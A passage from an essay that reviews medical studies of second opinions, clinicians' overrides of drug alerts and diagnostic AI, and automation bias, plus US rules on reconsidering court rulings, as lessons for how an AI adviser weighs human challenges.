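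The studies that checked who was right give very different answers. *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* reports that when a specialist re-read scans of head and neck cancers from other hospitals, the stage of the cancer changed in 56% of cases. Among patients who then had surgery, the removed tissue confirmed the specialist's reading 93% of the time. If stages changed as often among surgical patients as among the rest, the specialist was right in nearly nine out of ten of the changed cases, even if every mistake was in one of them. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* summarises a smaller study of 71 prostate scans, in which specialists disagreed with the original report in 30% of cases and were right in most of those.

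Breast screening gives the opposite result. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists read without seeing each other's verdicts. The first reader called back 2,928 women for further tests, and 616 of them (21%) had cancer. The second reader called back another 612 whom the first had cleared, and 82 of them (13%) had cancer, so the first reader was right in 87% of these disagreements.

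The 82 cancers are still a good reason to have a second reader. An adviser that had passed one of those 612 mammograms as clear should have continued to believe that the woman probably did not have cancer. It should also have supported calling her back, because a 13% chance of cancer is too high to ignore.

A record of past disputes is a guide only to disputes of the same kind. An adviser would be badly wrong if it applied the cancer specialists' 93% to the screening clinic, or the clinic's 13% to the cancer specialists.

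### Second opinions scored against an expert panel

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by giving many doctors the same material and scoring them all against one reference standard. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) did this with 240 growths of pigment cells, ranging from ordinary moles to invasive melanoma. Three experts agreed on a diagnosis for each growth and placed it in one of five classes of severity. 187 pathologists then each read 48 of the cases alone, with one slide per case.

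Piepkorn and colleagues simulated second opinions by combining the pathologists' independent readings afterwards, in every possible way. If two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the researchers added a third reading and used the majority diagnosis, or the middle one if all three differed.

Pathologists working alone misclassified 47.9% of the cases, compared with 44.8% when every case got a second opinion. The cases were harder than a normal workload, so these rates overstate the errors in everyday practice. But the improvement is small for a procedure that at least doubles the work.

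The reviewers' training mattered far more than their number:

| First reader | Second reader, and third if needed | Wrong after one reading | Wrong with second opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pathologist | General pathologists | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| General pathologist | General pathologist, then a skin specialist | 52.8% | 46.0% |
| General pathologist | Skin specialists | 52.8% | 40.7% |
| Skin specialist | Skin specialists | 40.5% | 36.7% |

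A general pathologist with two specialists available did no better than one specialist working alone. A laboratory that can send a slide to only one person would do best to send it to a specialist.

Second opinions halved the share of readings that were too severe, from 6.3% to 3.1%, but barely changed the share that were too mild, which was 41.6% before and 41.7% after. In general, a majority vote among independent readers reduces errors that each reader is unlikely to make and increases errors that each is likely to make. If three readers judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This is 90% when each reader is right 80% of the time, but only 35% when each is right 40% of the time. Most pathologists rated moderately abnormal moles as milder than the panel did, and adding second opinions raised the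 share of such readings from 62.8% to 65.8%.

Those moles had the worst results, with even three skin specialists together putting 65% of them in the wrong class. The specialists also misclassified 42% of the next class up, which includes melanomas that have not yet spread below the surface layer of the skin, and 38.5% of thin invasive melanomas. Piepkorn and colleagues explain that the features pathologists look for, such as size and symmetry, vary continuously, so each pathologist has to decide how much abnormality is too much. Adding another reader adds another threshold, but no further evidence about where the line should be. The panel that set the standard may also have drawn its lines in an unusual place, since the standard was itself the opinion of three people.

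Second opinions improved agreement much more than accuracy. Two single readings of the same case matched 54.8% of the time, and two verdicts that each included second opinions matched 64.3% of the time. Agreement therefore rose by 9.5 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 3.1. A hospital that judged second opinions by how consistent they made its reports would think they helped about three times as much as they did.

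Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, had earlier run the same kind of simulation on 240 breast biopsies, with 115 pathologists and another panel of three experts. Second opinions helped more here, cutting misclassification from 24.7% to 18.1% and reducing both overly severe and overly mild readings. The voting formula predicts a bigger gain in this study because the average pathologist was right about three times in four. When all the readers were pathologists who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week, misclassification fell to 14.3%. It stayed high for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancer. Single readers got 52.2% of these cases wrong, and no strategy brought the figure below 34%.

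These pathologists disagreed with one another on 29.6% of single readings, more often than they were wrong. The skin pathologists disagreed on 45.2%, less often than they were wrong, because so many of them made the same mistake. So even with identical slides and no selection of patients, a disagreement rate can overestimate or underestimate the error rate.

Elmore and colleagues used an expert panel as their standard rather than what later happened to the patients, because the biopsy itself, the treatment and the closer monitoring afterwards all change the course of the disease. If a woman stays well after surgery, her outcome doesn't show whether the growth removed was dangerous or harmless.

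### Which judgements to check

Most American pathology laboratories with a policy on second opinions require one for every new diagnosis of invasive cancer. In the breast simulation, this was the only strategy with no clear benefit. Misclassification fell from 24.7% to 23.9%, which could be due to chance. Pathologists seldom misdiagnose invasive breast cancer, so there was little to correct, though a laboratory may still want the extra certainty before major surgery.

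A similar policy did some harm with the skin growths. When only diagnoses of thicker melanoma got a second look, pathologists missed more real cases, and the error rate for that class rose from 27.9% to 33.6%. Reviewers could overturn a correct diagnosis of thicker melanoma, but they could not find one that the first reader had called something milder, because nobody reviewed the milder diagnoses. An AI adviser could likewise end up missing more disease if doctors challenged only its alarms, even if it answered every challenge sensibly.

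The pathologists' own doubts were a better guide. They said they would want a second opinion on 43.4% of their skin readings. Checking only those readings cut misclassification to 45.5%, which was most of the reduction achieved by checking every reading. In the breast study, second opinions helped most when the first reader had doubts, but they also improved readings when the first reader had none.

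### Does seeing the first opinion sway the second?

No reader in these simulations knew another's diagnosis, although in practice second readers often do, and most prefer to. Elmore also led a randomised trial of how this knowledge affects their diagnoses, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022).

In the trial's first phase, 149 dermatopathologists each read 18 skin biopsies without knowing anyone else's diagnosis. In the second phase, at least a year later, they read the same slides again without knowing that they had seen them before. For a random selection of cases, they also saw an actual diagnosis from another dermatopathologist. The researchers always chose one that was more severe or less severe than the participant's own first reading. For the remaining cases, participants learned only that no earlier diagnosis was available.

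Those remaining cases provide a needed baseline, because pathologists often change their minds about a difficult slide with no prompting. Compared with that baseline, participants who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe one, and those who saw a milder diagnosis were 1.38 times as likely to move to a milder one. Both effects were well beyond what chance would produce.

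Participants also moved away from correct diagnoses. *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* (MDedge) reports separate results for participants whose first reading was right and those whose first reading was wrong. Seeing a more severe diagnosis made an upward move in severity 1.96 times as likely when the first reading was right and 1.46 times as likely when it was wrong. The higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that correct readers were easier to sway, because they may have been less likely to move up in the first place. If, for example, 10% of right readings and 25% of wrong ones would have moved up anyway, the earlier diagnosis would have caused about 10 extra moves per 100 right readings and 12 per 100 wrong ones. The uncertainty ranges of the two ratios also overlap. For downward moves, the ratios were almost equal, at 1.37 and 1.32.

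The figures rule out the possibility that these experts accepted only helpful diagnoses and resisted mistaken ones. The experts also could not tell that they were being influenced. Before the trial, 31% of them had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, yet the diagnoses they were shown, misleading or not, moved this group in the same directions as the others. Their upward shift was somewhat smaller (1.29 against 1.64), but the difference could be due to chance.

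Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggested in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the effects were large because the biopsies were so hard to diagnose. She added that second opinions matter most in hard cases.

Doctors do not always follow a colleague in this way. Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012), in *Do first opinions affect second opinions?*, gave 332 Israeli doctors eight written cases and asked them to choose a treatment. One group learned what another doctor had recommended, and a control group did not. Orthopaedic surgeons who read that a colleague had suggested a more invasive treatment were more likely to choose one, but the effect was clear in only four of the eight cases when each was analysed separately. The researchers found no clear effect among neurologists. Experience made no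 difference in either specialty. The cases had no established right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the surgeons who followed their colleague chose better or worse.

### Influence is not always harmful

Being influenced by a competent colleague is often reasonable, since the colleague's opinion is evidence. The trial tested well whether influence exists, but it was poorly suited to showing whether that influence does harm overall, because participants saw only diagnoses that differed from their own. Anyone who had been right the first time therefore always saw a wong diagnosis. In ordinary practice, a pathologist who would have been right alone will often see a first opinion that is also right.

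*Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022) compared three procedures for diagnosing 100 skin growths, 20 from each class of severity. A single dermatopathologist agreed with the expert panel on 65.3% of cases. When three worked independently and the majority or middle diagnosis was used, agreement rose to 69.2%. When three worked in sequence, each seeing the earlier diagnoses, it was 69.9%. Second opinions therefore helped by about the same amount whether or not readers could see the earlier diagnoses.

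Readers who had seen the earlier diagnoses agreed more often than blinded readers, but their agreement was slightly less reliable. All three readers agreed in 49.9% of cases when they worked blind and in 59.8% when they did not. Where the final diagnosis was wrong, the three were unanimous 19% of the time when blind and 30% of the time when not. These figures imply that roughly 12% of unanimous verdicts from blinded readers were wrong, compared with 15% from readers who had seen the earlier diagnoses. Split verdicts were wrong about half the time under both procedures. These results are much as the arithmetic of seen and unseen answers predicts, in that seeing earlier answers made agreement weaker evidence but left disagreement equally informative.

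Readers did not allow for this. Third readers who agreed with both earlier diagnoses were more confident than those who faced any disagreement, even when all three diagnoses were wrong. For one thick melanoma, 7 of the 16 trios who worked in sequence reached a diagnosis at least two classes too mild, and two of those seven were unanimous. A doctor who received one of those unanimous diagnoses would have no reason to look further.

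### When blinding is worth its cost

Blinding produces more disagreements, which somebody has to settle. In Kerr and colleagues' study, it added about 10 split verdicts per 100 cases without making the final diagnosis more accurate. A hospital that settles cases by vote therefore gains little from blinding. It is useful when people treat agreement as a reason to stop checking, or when a disagreement sends the case to someone who will examine it carefully.

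English breast screening is set up in the second way. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* draws on records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres, where a further review settled every disagreement between the two readers. A second reader who could see that the first wanted to call a woman back was more likely to agree, and the case then went without review. When the second reader was blinded to the first's decision, the odds of a woman being called back were about 8% lower, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. Of the women called back, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader was blinded and 20.6% when not. Blinding was not assigned at random, so other differences may account for part of the gap, but the results suggest that the reviews caught false alarms that an unblinded second reader would have agreed with.

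The main objection to blinding is that a first report contains useful information besides the diagnosis. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, accepted the trial's basic finding but told MDedge that the report sometimes contains critical information, and that doctors should decide case by case whether to read it. Hiding the earlier doctor's file would have made little sense for the undiagnosed patients in Utrecht, because the file usually contained no diagnosis that could bias anyone, and without it the clinic would have repeated even more tests.

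But a hospital can usually pass on the facts and hold back the conclusion. A second pathologist needs to know the patient's age, where the growth was and what earlier tests found, but doesn't need to know at first that a colleague called it "probably benign". Kerr and colleagues propose that the second reader start blind, and that the two doctors then discuss the case if they disagree. Neither of the skin studies tested this combination, so its effect on accuracy is unknown, but it would at least preserve an independent opinion before any discussion. It need not take much longer. Most of the dermatopathologists in the study said they already look at the slides before reading the first opinion and settle on a diagnosis after reading it, so the only extra step would be to write down a diagnosis before opening the report.

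## When clinicians override a machine, who is right?

Doctors often act against a computer's advice, and hospitals record many of these overrides. Much of the research concerns prescribing software, which shows an alert when a doctor orders a drug that might react with another drug, trigger a known allergy or be too strong for a patient with weak kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the alert.

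*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of them, depending on the study. Reviewers checked overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines, and judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. They approved at least 63% of overrides of allergy alerts, but at most 57% of overrides of warnings about drugs for older patients. For alerts about interactions between two drugs, the share ranged from 0% to 95%.

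Some of that range probably arises because each team of reviewers wrote its own criteria and chose its own sample. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at outpatients between 2009 and 2011 and found that 68% of 496 overrides of interaction alerts were appropriate. Another study in the review, also of outpatients in those years, put the figure at 12%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but that shows only that they applied the same criteria in the same way.

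In one intensive-care study, overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate led to 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100, compared with 2.7 per 100 for those judged appropriate, and the odds of harm were about six times as high. The gap was widest for kidney alerts (30.8 against none) and narrow for dose alerts (17.6 against 11.1). If the reviewers knew which patients had come to harm, outcome bias may have widened these gaps.

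### The reasons doctors give

Doctors often accept an alert's warning even when they override it. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27%). A doctor who gives either reason accepts that the two drugs can interact and plans to manage the risk. An AI adviser should therefore not lower its estimate of the risk, though it might ask whether anyone has ordered the blood test needed to monitor the patient. Poly and colleagues point out that the studies could not confirm that doctors who promised to monitor a patient had done so.

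Another common reason for overrides, "patient has tolerated it before", draws on information the software lacks. The software may have a record of an old penicillin allergy but no record that the patient took penicillin last spring and was fine. That fact is strong evidence against the alert, and it helps explain why reviewers approved most overrides of allergy alerts.

That a patient has tolerated a drug before is a much weaker reason to override an alert when the alert is about the kidneys. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 289 overrides of kidney alerts at clinics affiliated with two Boston hospitals and judged 29% of them appropriate. Physicians and nurse practitioners gave "patient has tolerated this drug in the past" as the reason for 180 overrides, and the reviewers upheld 58 (32%).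 A patient who tolerated a drug last year may not tolerate it now if their kidneys have declined, so the reviewers looked for stable kidney function over the previous six months. They could not always find the evidence in the chart, so some of the other 122 overrides may have been justified too. Reviewers upheld 36% of overrides for renewed prescriptions but only 5% when the drug was new to the patient, probably because a patient starting a drug usually has no history of tolerating it.

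How often a doctor overrides alerts also affects how much evidence each override provides. The 25 most frequent overriders in the kidney study rejected 95% of their alerts, and 28% of those overrides were appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, they rejected about 27 that were wrong for the patient and 68 that were right. Even if all five alerts they accepted were right, they rejected 68 of 73 right alerts (93%) and all of the wrong ones. Their overrides therefore had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.07, which is almost no evidence against the alert. The less frequent overriders rejected 79% of their alerts, and about as many of their overrides were appropriate (32%), but the same calculation allows a ratio of up to 1.39. When a system produces too many alerts, doctors get used to dismissing them, and their overrides then provide very little evidence about which alerts are wrong.

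### Disagreements over lung clots

Drug alerts mostly apply fixed rules, whereas an AI that reads scans makes its own judgement, so radiologists' overrides of it are closer to a second opinion. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans for suspected lung clots, read by 389 radiologists before and after an American hospital system introduced an AI detector. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it reported no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one.

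Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. But because most scans show no clot, radiologists would agree with a larger share of the negative results even if they never looked at the AI's output. Suppose one scan in ten has a clot, and a radiologist and an AI, working independently, each find 90% of clots and wrongly report one on 1% of clean scans. The radiologist would agree with 98% of the AI's negative results and 82% of its positive ones. In the hospital data, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common, with radiologists rejecting a positive result on 1.7% of scans and diagnosing a clot the AI had not flagged on 1.6%.

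Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and the fear of being sued encourage radiologists to go along with the AI.

These explanations have different consequences for an AI that learns from overrides. If radiologists had learned to recognise good flags, they would have stopped rejecting those while still rejecting false ones, and each remaining override would be stronger evidence that the flag was false. If they had become more deferential, they would also have accepted more false flags. Their overrides might then be about as informative as before, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that a flag was correct. The study had no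 reference standard, so it cannot show which happened.

Radiologists also differed widely in how often they rejected the AI's flags. Even five years after the AI arrived, the most sceptical rejected about half, while the typical radiologist rejected almost none. Some of this spread must be chance. A typical radiologist read about five of these scans a month, and the AI flagged about one in nine, so many radiologists saw only about seven flags a year. Rejecting three or four of them would make someone look highly sceptical. Years of experience had no clear relationship with how often radiologists agreed with the AI.

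Radiologists' override rates varied with how often they checked the image behind an alert, which they could see by hovering over it. Those who did this for about a quarter of alerts rejected 9% of flags, while those who did it least and those who did it most both rejected about 19%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who checked least ignored the AI, while those who checked most examined its evidence and found faults. If so, overrides by two radiologists with the same override rate could deserve very different weight.

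Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days, but the AI and the radiologist had disagreed about very few of them, so the repeat scans give little evidence of who had been right. The published percentages imply that the radiologist had rejected an AI flag for about 26 of these patients. On the second scan, the AI and the radiologist agreed that about 17 of them had no clot and about 8 had one. For roughly 48 patients, the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. On the second scan, both reported no clot in 26 of these patients, and the radiologist again diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag in 15.

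The repeat scans don't prove that the radiologists were wrong in those 26 cases. Patients diagnosed with a clot normally get blood thinners, so the clot may be gone by the second scan. Even when the AI and the radiologist both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans. A new clot can also form within a month, so the radiologists did not necessarily miss a clot in the 8 cases where they rejected the AI's flag and both later found one. And doctors order repeat scans for patients who are getting worse or whose diagnosis is in doubt, so the results are a poor guide to other patients.

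### Scoring each override

To find out who was right, researchers need a reference standard for every case. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had one for each of the 100 eardrum photographs in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Thirteen ear, nose and throat doctors in Seoul diagnosed the photographs, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI's answer on the screen. Three were professors, five were senior residents (doctors well into their specialist training) and five were junior residents. The main question was whether each image showed a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images.

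The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 95.9% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33 (31.7%).

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis differed from the AI's | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50 | 157 | 188 | 395 |
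| Right after accepting | 48 (96%) | 152 (97%) | 179 (95%) | 379 (96%) |
| Rejected the AI's answer | 26 | 30 | 48 | 104 |
| Right after rejecting | 11 (42%) | 14 (47%) | 8 (17%) | 33 (32%) |
| AI wrong when rejected | 11–13 | 14–20 | 8–16 | 33–49 |

When junior residents rejected the AI's answer, they were right in 8 of 48 cases, or 17%. In the other 40, both they and the AI could have been wrong, because there were three possible answers. The last row of the table gives the possible range. The AI was wrong on five images, so the five junior residents saw 25 wrong answers in total. They accepted nine of these and replaced eight with the right answer, which leaves at most eight that they could have replaced with another wrong answer.

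The same method gives the doctors' correction and retention rates if we treat the AI's answer as the challenge. The AI was right in between 434 and 450 of the 499 disagreements, and the doctors switched to its answer in 379 of those cases, a correction rate of 84% to 87%. In the 41 to 46 cases where the doctor had been right and the AI wrong, the doctor ended with the right answer about 70% of the time, which is the retention rate.

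The doctors rejected at least 55 correct answers from the AI and accepted 16 wrong ones. With its help, they were right in 90% of readings, far better than they had managed alone but below the AI's own 95%.

### How much should an override count?

An AI could use a table like this to decide how far to lower its confidence when a particular kind of person overrides it. The ear AI could start out 95% sure. When a junior resident disagreed at first, saw the AI's answer and still rejected it, the AI was right 67% to 83% of the time, so it should become less sure but keep its answer. When a professor did the same, the AI was right only 50% to 58% of the time, and when a senior resident did, 33% to 53%. The senior resident was right in 47% of those cases, so neither side had a clear advantage.

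If the AI used the average for all 13 doctors, it would put its chance of being right at 53% to 68% after every rejection. That is too low for junior residents and probably too high for senior residents. Job titles also can't replace a doctor's track record. Professors were the most accurate when working alone, but in disputes they rejected more than a fifth of the AI's correct answers, compared with a tenth or less for senior residents.

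Likelihood ratios from the same data are more useful when the AI's starting confidence varies. Professors rejected 11 to 13 of the 15 wrong answers and 13 to 15 of the 285 right ones, so a professor's rejection was 14 to 19 times as likely when the AI was wrong as when it was right. For junior residents, the ratio was about 4 to 10. If the AI was only 80% sure of its answer on an image, a professor's rejection would lower its confidence to 22% and a junior resident's to about 50%, using the low end of each range.

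These ratios are too uncertain to use as they stand. All the evidence about how doctors respond to the AI's mistakes comes from the same five images. Only three professors took part, so their 26 rejections were not independent. Even if they had been, the true share that were right could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%. The doctors also sometimes changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI, since 33 of the 46 right diagnoses that became wrong had already matched the AI's answer. Half of all readings took three seconds or less, which is less time than a doctor would spend on a difficult patient.

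The test set probably also made the AI look better than it is. Two otologists (ear specialists) labelled the images, and Yi and colleagues kept only those on which the two agreed. This would have removed many cases where an experienced doctor could reasonably disagree with the AI. The AI also learned from images that otologists had labelled the same way, so its 95% measures how well it reproduces their judgement.

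A hospital that wants to know how often its own doctors are right to override the AI therefore has to keep measuring this itself. The AI was right in most of the disputes over clots on heart scans but in almost none of those over lung nodules, so no single figure could describe both. The figure can also change within one hospital. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser's warning that a software update to the AI or the scanner can alter performance without even experienced radiologists noticing. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on cases representative of its own patients.

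A doctor's reliability is hard to measure from only a few disputes. A sensible compromise is to start with the average for the doctor's group and give the doctor's own record more weight as cases accumulate. A junior resident who had won two of three disputes would then be treated much like other junior residents, while one who had won forty of sixty would be judged more on their own record.

### Following a machine that is wrong

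Doctors who give a machine's advice too much weight show automation bias, and those who give it too little show automation neglect. These errors are the human counterparts of sycophancy and stubbornness in an AI. Both affect what an AI can learn from a doctor's response, because automation bias makes agreement less informative and automation neglect leads to overrides that the evidence does not support.

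AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The typical reader found 71% of these when working alone, but only 39% with the AI.

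The AI had only failed to mark these cancers. An adviser that doesn't flag a finding can therefore influence a doctor as much as one that gives a wrong opinion, and the doctor's agreement is then weak evidence that the adviser was right.

Eye tracking showed that readers paused slightly less often on these images when they had the AI (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47), and for slightly less time. The researchers take this as a sign that the readers searched less hard. But the changes are small compared with a fall of 32 percentage points, so the readers may also have seen some of the cancers and decided they were harmless because the AI had not marked them.

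Wrong marks on healthy breasts did not have the same effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI and only 21% without it. They may have become good at dismissing false marks. The AI also gave each mark a score, and a low score may have reassured them. In one healthy case, where the AI's marks had scores of 35% or less, the number of readers who wanted to call the woman back fell from six to two. Readers may also have called back fewer women in general the second time, which would explain both the missed cancers and the drop in false alarms.

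Other experiments have deliberately given readers wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on six breast radiologists who read 200 mammograms with an AI. The researchers had shifted the AI's recommendation by one category in 30% of cases. The radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 36% of the altered cases when they saw it first, and switched to it in 34% when they gave their own reading first. Recording an opinion first therefore did little to protect it, though it does leave a record of it. The 36% probably overstates the AI's influence, because a radiologist reading alone would sometimes have chosen the wrong category anyway.

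*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with larger effects. In it, 27 radiologists reading mammograms saw ten correct suggestions in a row, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The initial correct suggestions were meant to establish the system's credibility and may account for some of the difference.

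Advice from a language model can have a similar effect. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right next step for a patient 84% of the time when the model's risk estimate was correct and 67% of the time when the researchers had made it wrong. The drop occurred mainly among residents early in their training.

Showing doctors the AI's reasons may help, but the evidence conflicts. In the experiment with shifted recommendations, adding a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on cut the rate of following wrong advice by about half, to 18% and 17%. But the heatmaps came in the last of three rounds, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. If the heatmaps came from the unaltered AI, they would also sometimes have contradicted the false recommendation, whereas the heatmap of an AI that is actually mistaken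 will usually support the mistake. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) found that 92 radiologists followed wrong suggestions whether or not they had access to heatmaps and other explanations. A video warning about the limitations of AI did not prevent this either.

Accepting an AI's advice is not always a sign of bias. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked residents why they had changed their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. Some said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others that they trusted it more than themselves. Agreement from the first group is some evidence that the AI was right, because they had new evidence from the image, while the second group had mostly repeated the AI's opinion. When residents became more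 confident without changing their reading, trust in the AI was the main reason.

### Giving a machine too little weight

Experiments that test doctors with wrong advice can show how often they follow it, but not how often they would reject correct advice. A doctor who ignored the AI completely would get a perfect score for resisting its errors. In ordinary use, where most of the advice is right, ignoring it may do more harm than following it.

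In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 professional radiologists for both faults. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates closer to the AI's but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

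To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source, using a version of the odds calculation with two added exponents:

new odds = (own odds)^*d* × (likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate)^*b*

Someone who used both sources properly would give a weight of 1 to the AI's evidence (*b*) and to their own (*d*). Automation bias means that *b* is greater than *d*, and automation neglect means that it is smaller. The best-fitting values for the radiologists were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, and the AI provides independent evidence that favours it by 9 to 1. The radiologist should move to 69%, but with these weights would reach only 34%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, also finds automation neglect.

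The second mistake was to treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence when both estimates were based on the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 60%, and the AI's estimate is 40%. Since 40% is well above 10%, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent will take it as support for the diagnosis and, with the weights above, move up to 69%. But the AI has probably picked up the same shadow and given it less weight, which is usually a reason to move down. The radiologists' actual estimates showed this pattern. When the AI was uncertain, they tended to raise their estimates where they should have lowered them, and they became less accurate. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its help made them more accurate.

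These results do not contradict the mammography experiments. A radiologist who gives an AI a quarter of the weight it deserves will still accept some of its errors, particularly on cases where the radiologist was unsure. The doctors in the ear study accepted some wrong advice and rejected a larger amount of good advice. People may also treat machines differently from colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly after a wrong first reading by an AI as after one by a human. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

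Automation neglect affects how an AI should treat a doctor who has read its report and still disagrees. The doctor's final estimate may give the AI's evidence only a fraction of its proper weight, in which case the AI should adopt a figure between its own estimate and the doctor's. The radiologists in this experiment varied a good deal, and their years of experience did not predict who would benefit from the AI's help.

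Agarwal and colleagues also found that giving radiologists the clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their estimates about 4% closer to the reference standard, the average opinion of five chest specialists who had seen the history. The history therefore brought radiologists closer to expert opinion, but not necessarily to the truth. An X-ray may show a cloudy patch that could be pus, fluid or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, an infection is likely, but without one the doctor has to take cancer more seriously. An AI that has seen only the image should therefore give more weight to an override that mentions that the patient has no persistent cough than to one that offers another opinion of the patch.

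### Overrides for reasons other than accuracy

An override can also be sensible when the AI's answer is more likely to be right. If a woman has a 13% chance of breast cancer, an AI may report "no cancer", and a radiologist who agrees with the 13% estimate may still call her back. If that callback is scored as a diagnosis of cancer, it will count as an override, and as a mistake 87% of the time.

The reasons doctors give for overriding drug alerts include that there is no reasonable alternative, that the benefit outweighs the risk, and that the patient's insurance will not cover the substitute. Judges who depart from a computer's risk score may likewise be weighing something other than the risk. None of these overrides shows that the machine's estimate was wrong, and an AI that lowered its confidence after each one would learn to underestimate real dangers.

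Agarwal and colleagues avoided the problem by asking each radiologist separately how likely the condition was and whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Few hospital systems ask doctors for a probability when they override a machine, but many already ask for a reason. With even a short list of reasons that separated "I think this is wrong" from "I accept this but have decided otherwise", hospitals could tell which overrides belong in the AI's record of disputes.

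## When do courts reopen a decision, and what does that achieve?

Someone thinks almost every court ruling is wrong, so courts have had to decide what a challenge must contain before a judge will reconsider. Rules 59(e) and 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let a party in a US federal civil case ask the court to reconsider its own ruling.

Rule 59(e) gives a party 28 days from the judgment to ask the court to change it, with no extensions. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Banister v. Davis* (2020) that the rule is meant to let trial courts correct their own mistakes promptly. A party can point to a clear error, a change in the law since the ruling, or evidence that nobody could have produced earlier, although new law and new evidence seldom turn up within 28 days. The court will not consider arguments or evidence that the party could have presented before the ruling.

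Rule 60(b) covers later requests to reopen a decision. Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 60* lists its grounds, which include excusable mistakes, newly discovered evidence and fraud by the other side. The U.S. Court of International Trade, which has its own version of the rule, gives parties at most a year to raise any of these three grounds.

Under these rules, a party can neither repeat its old arguments nor add new ones that it could have made before. IP/DE, a blog about patent cases in Delaware, calls this a catch-22. In one case, Judge Connolly of Delaware's federal court ignored many of the plaintiffs' points because they had already made them in a 113-page joint brief and at a hearing. For much the same reason, a second "are you sure?" should barely change an adviser's mind.

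But a challenge can succeed without new evidence if it identifies a specific mistake. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware will reconsider a ruling if the judge plainly misunderstood a party or decided a question that neither side had raised. The equivalent in the clot case would be a radiologist telling the AI that it described the left lung when the disputed spot is in the right one. The AI can check that against the same scan.

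### Who had the better view?

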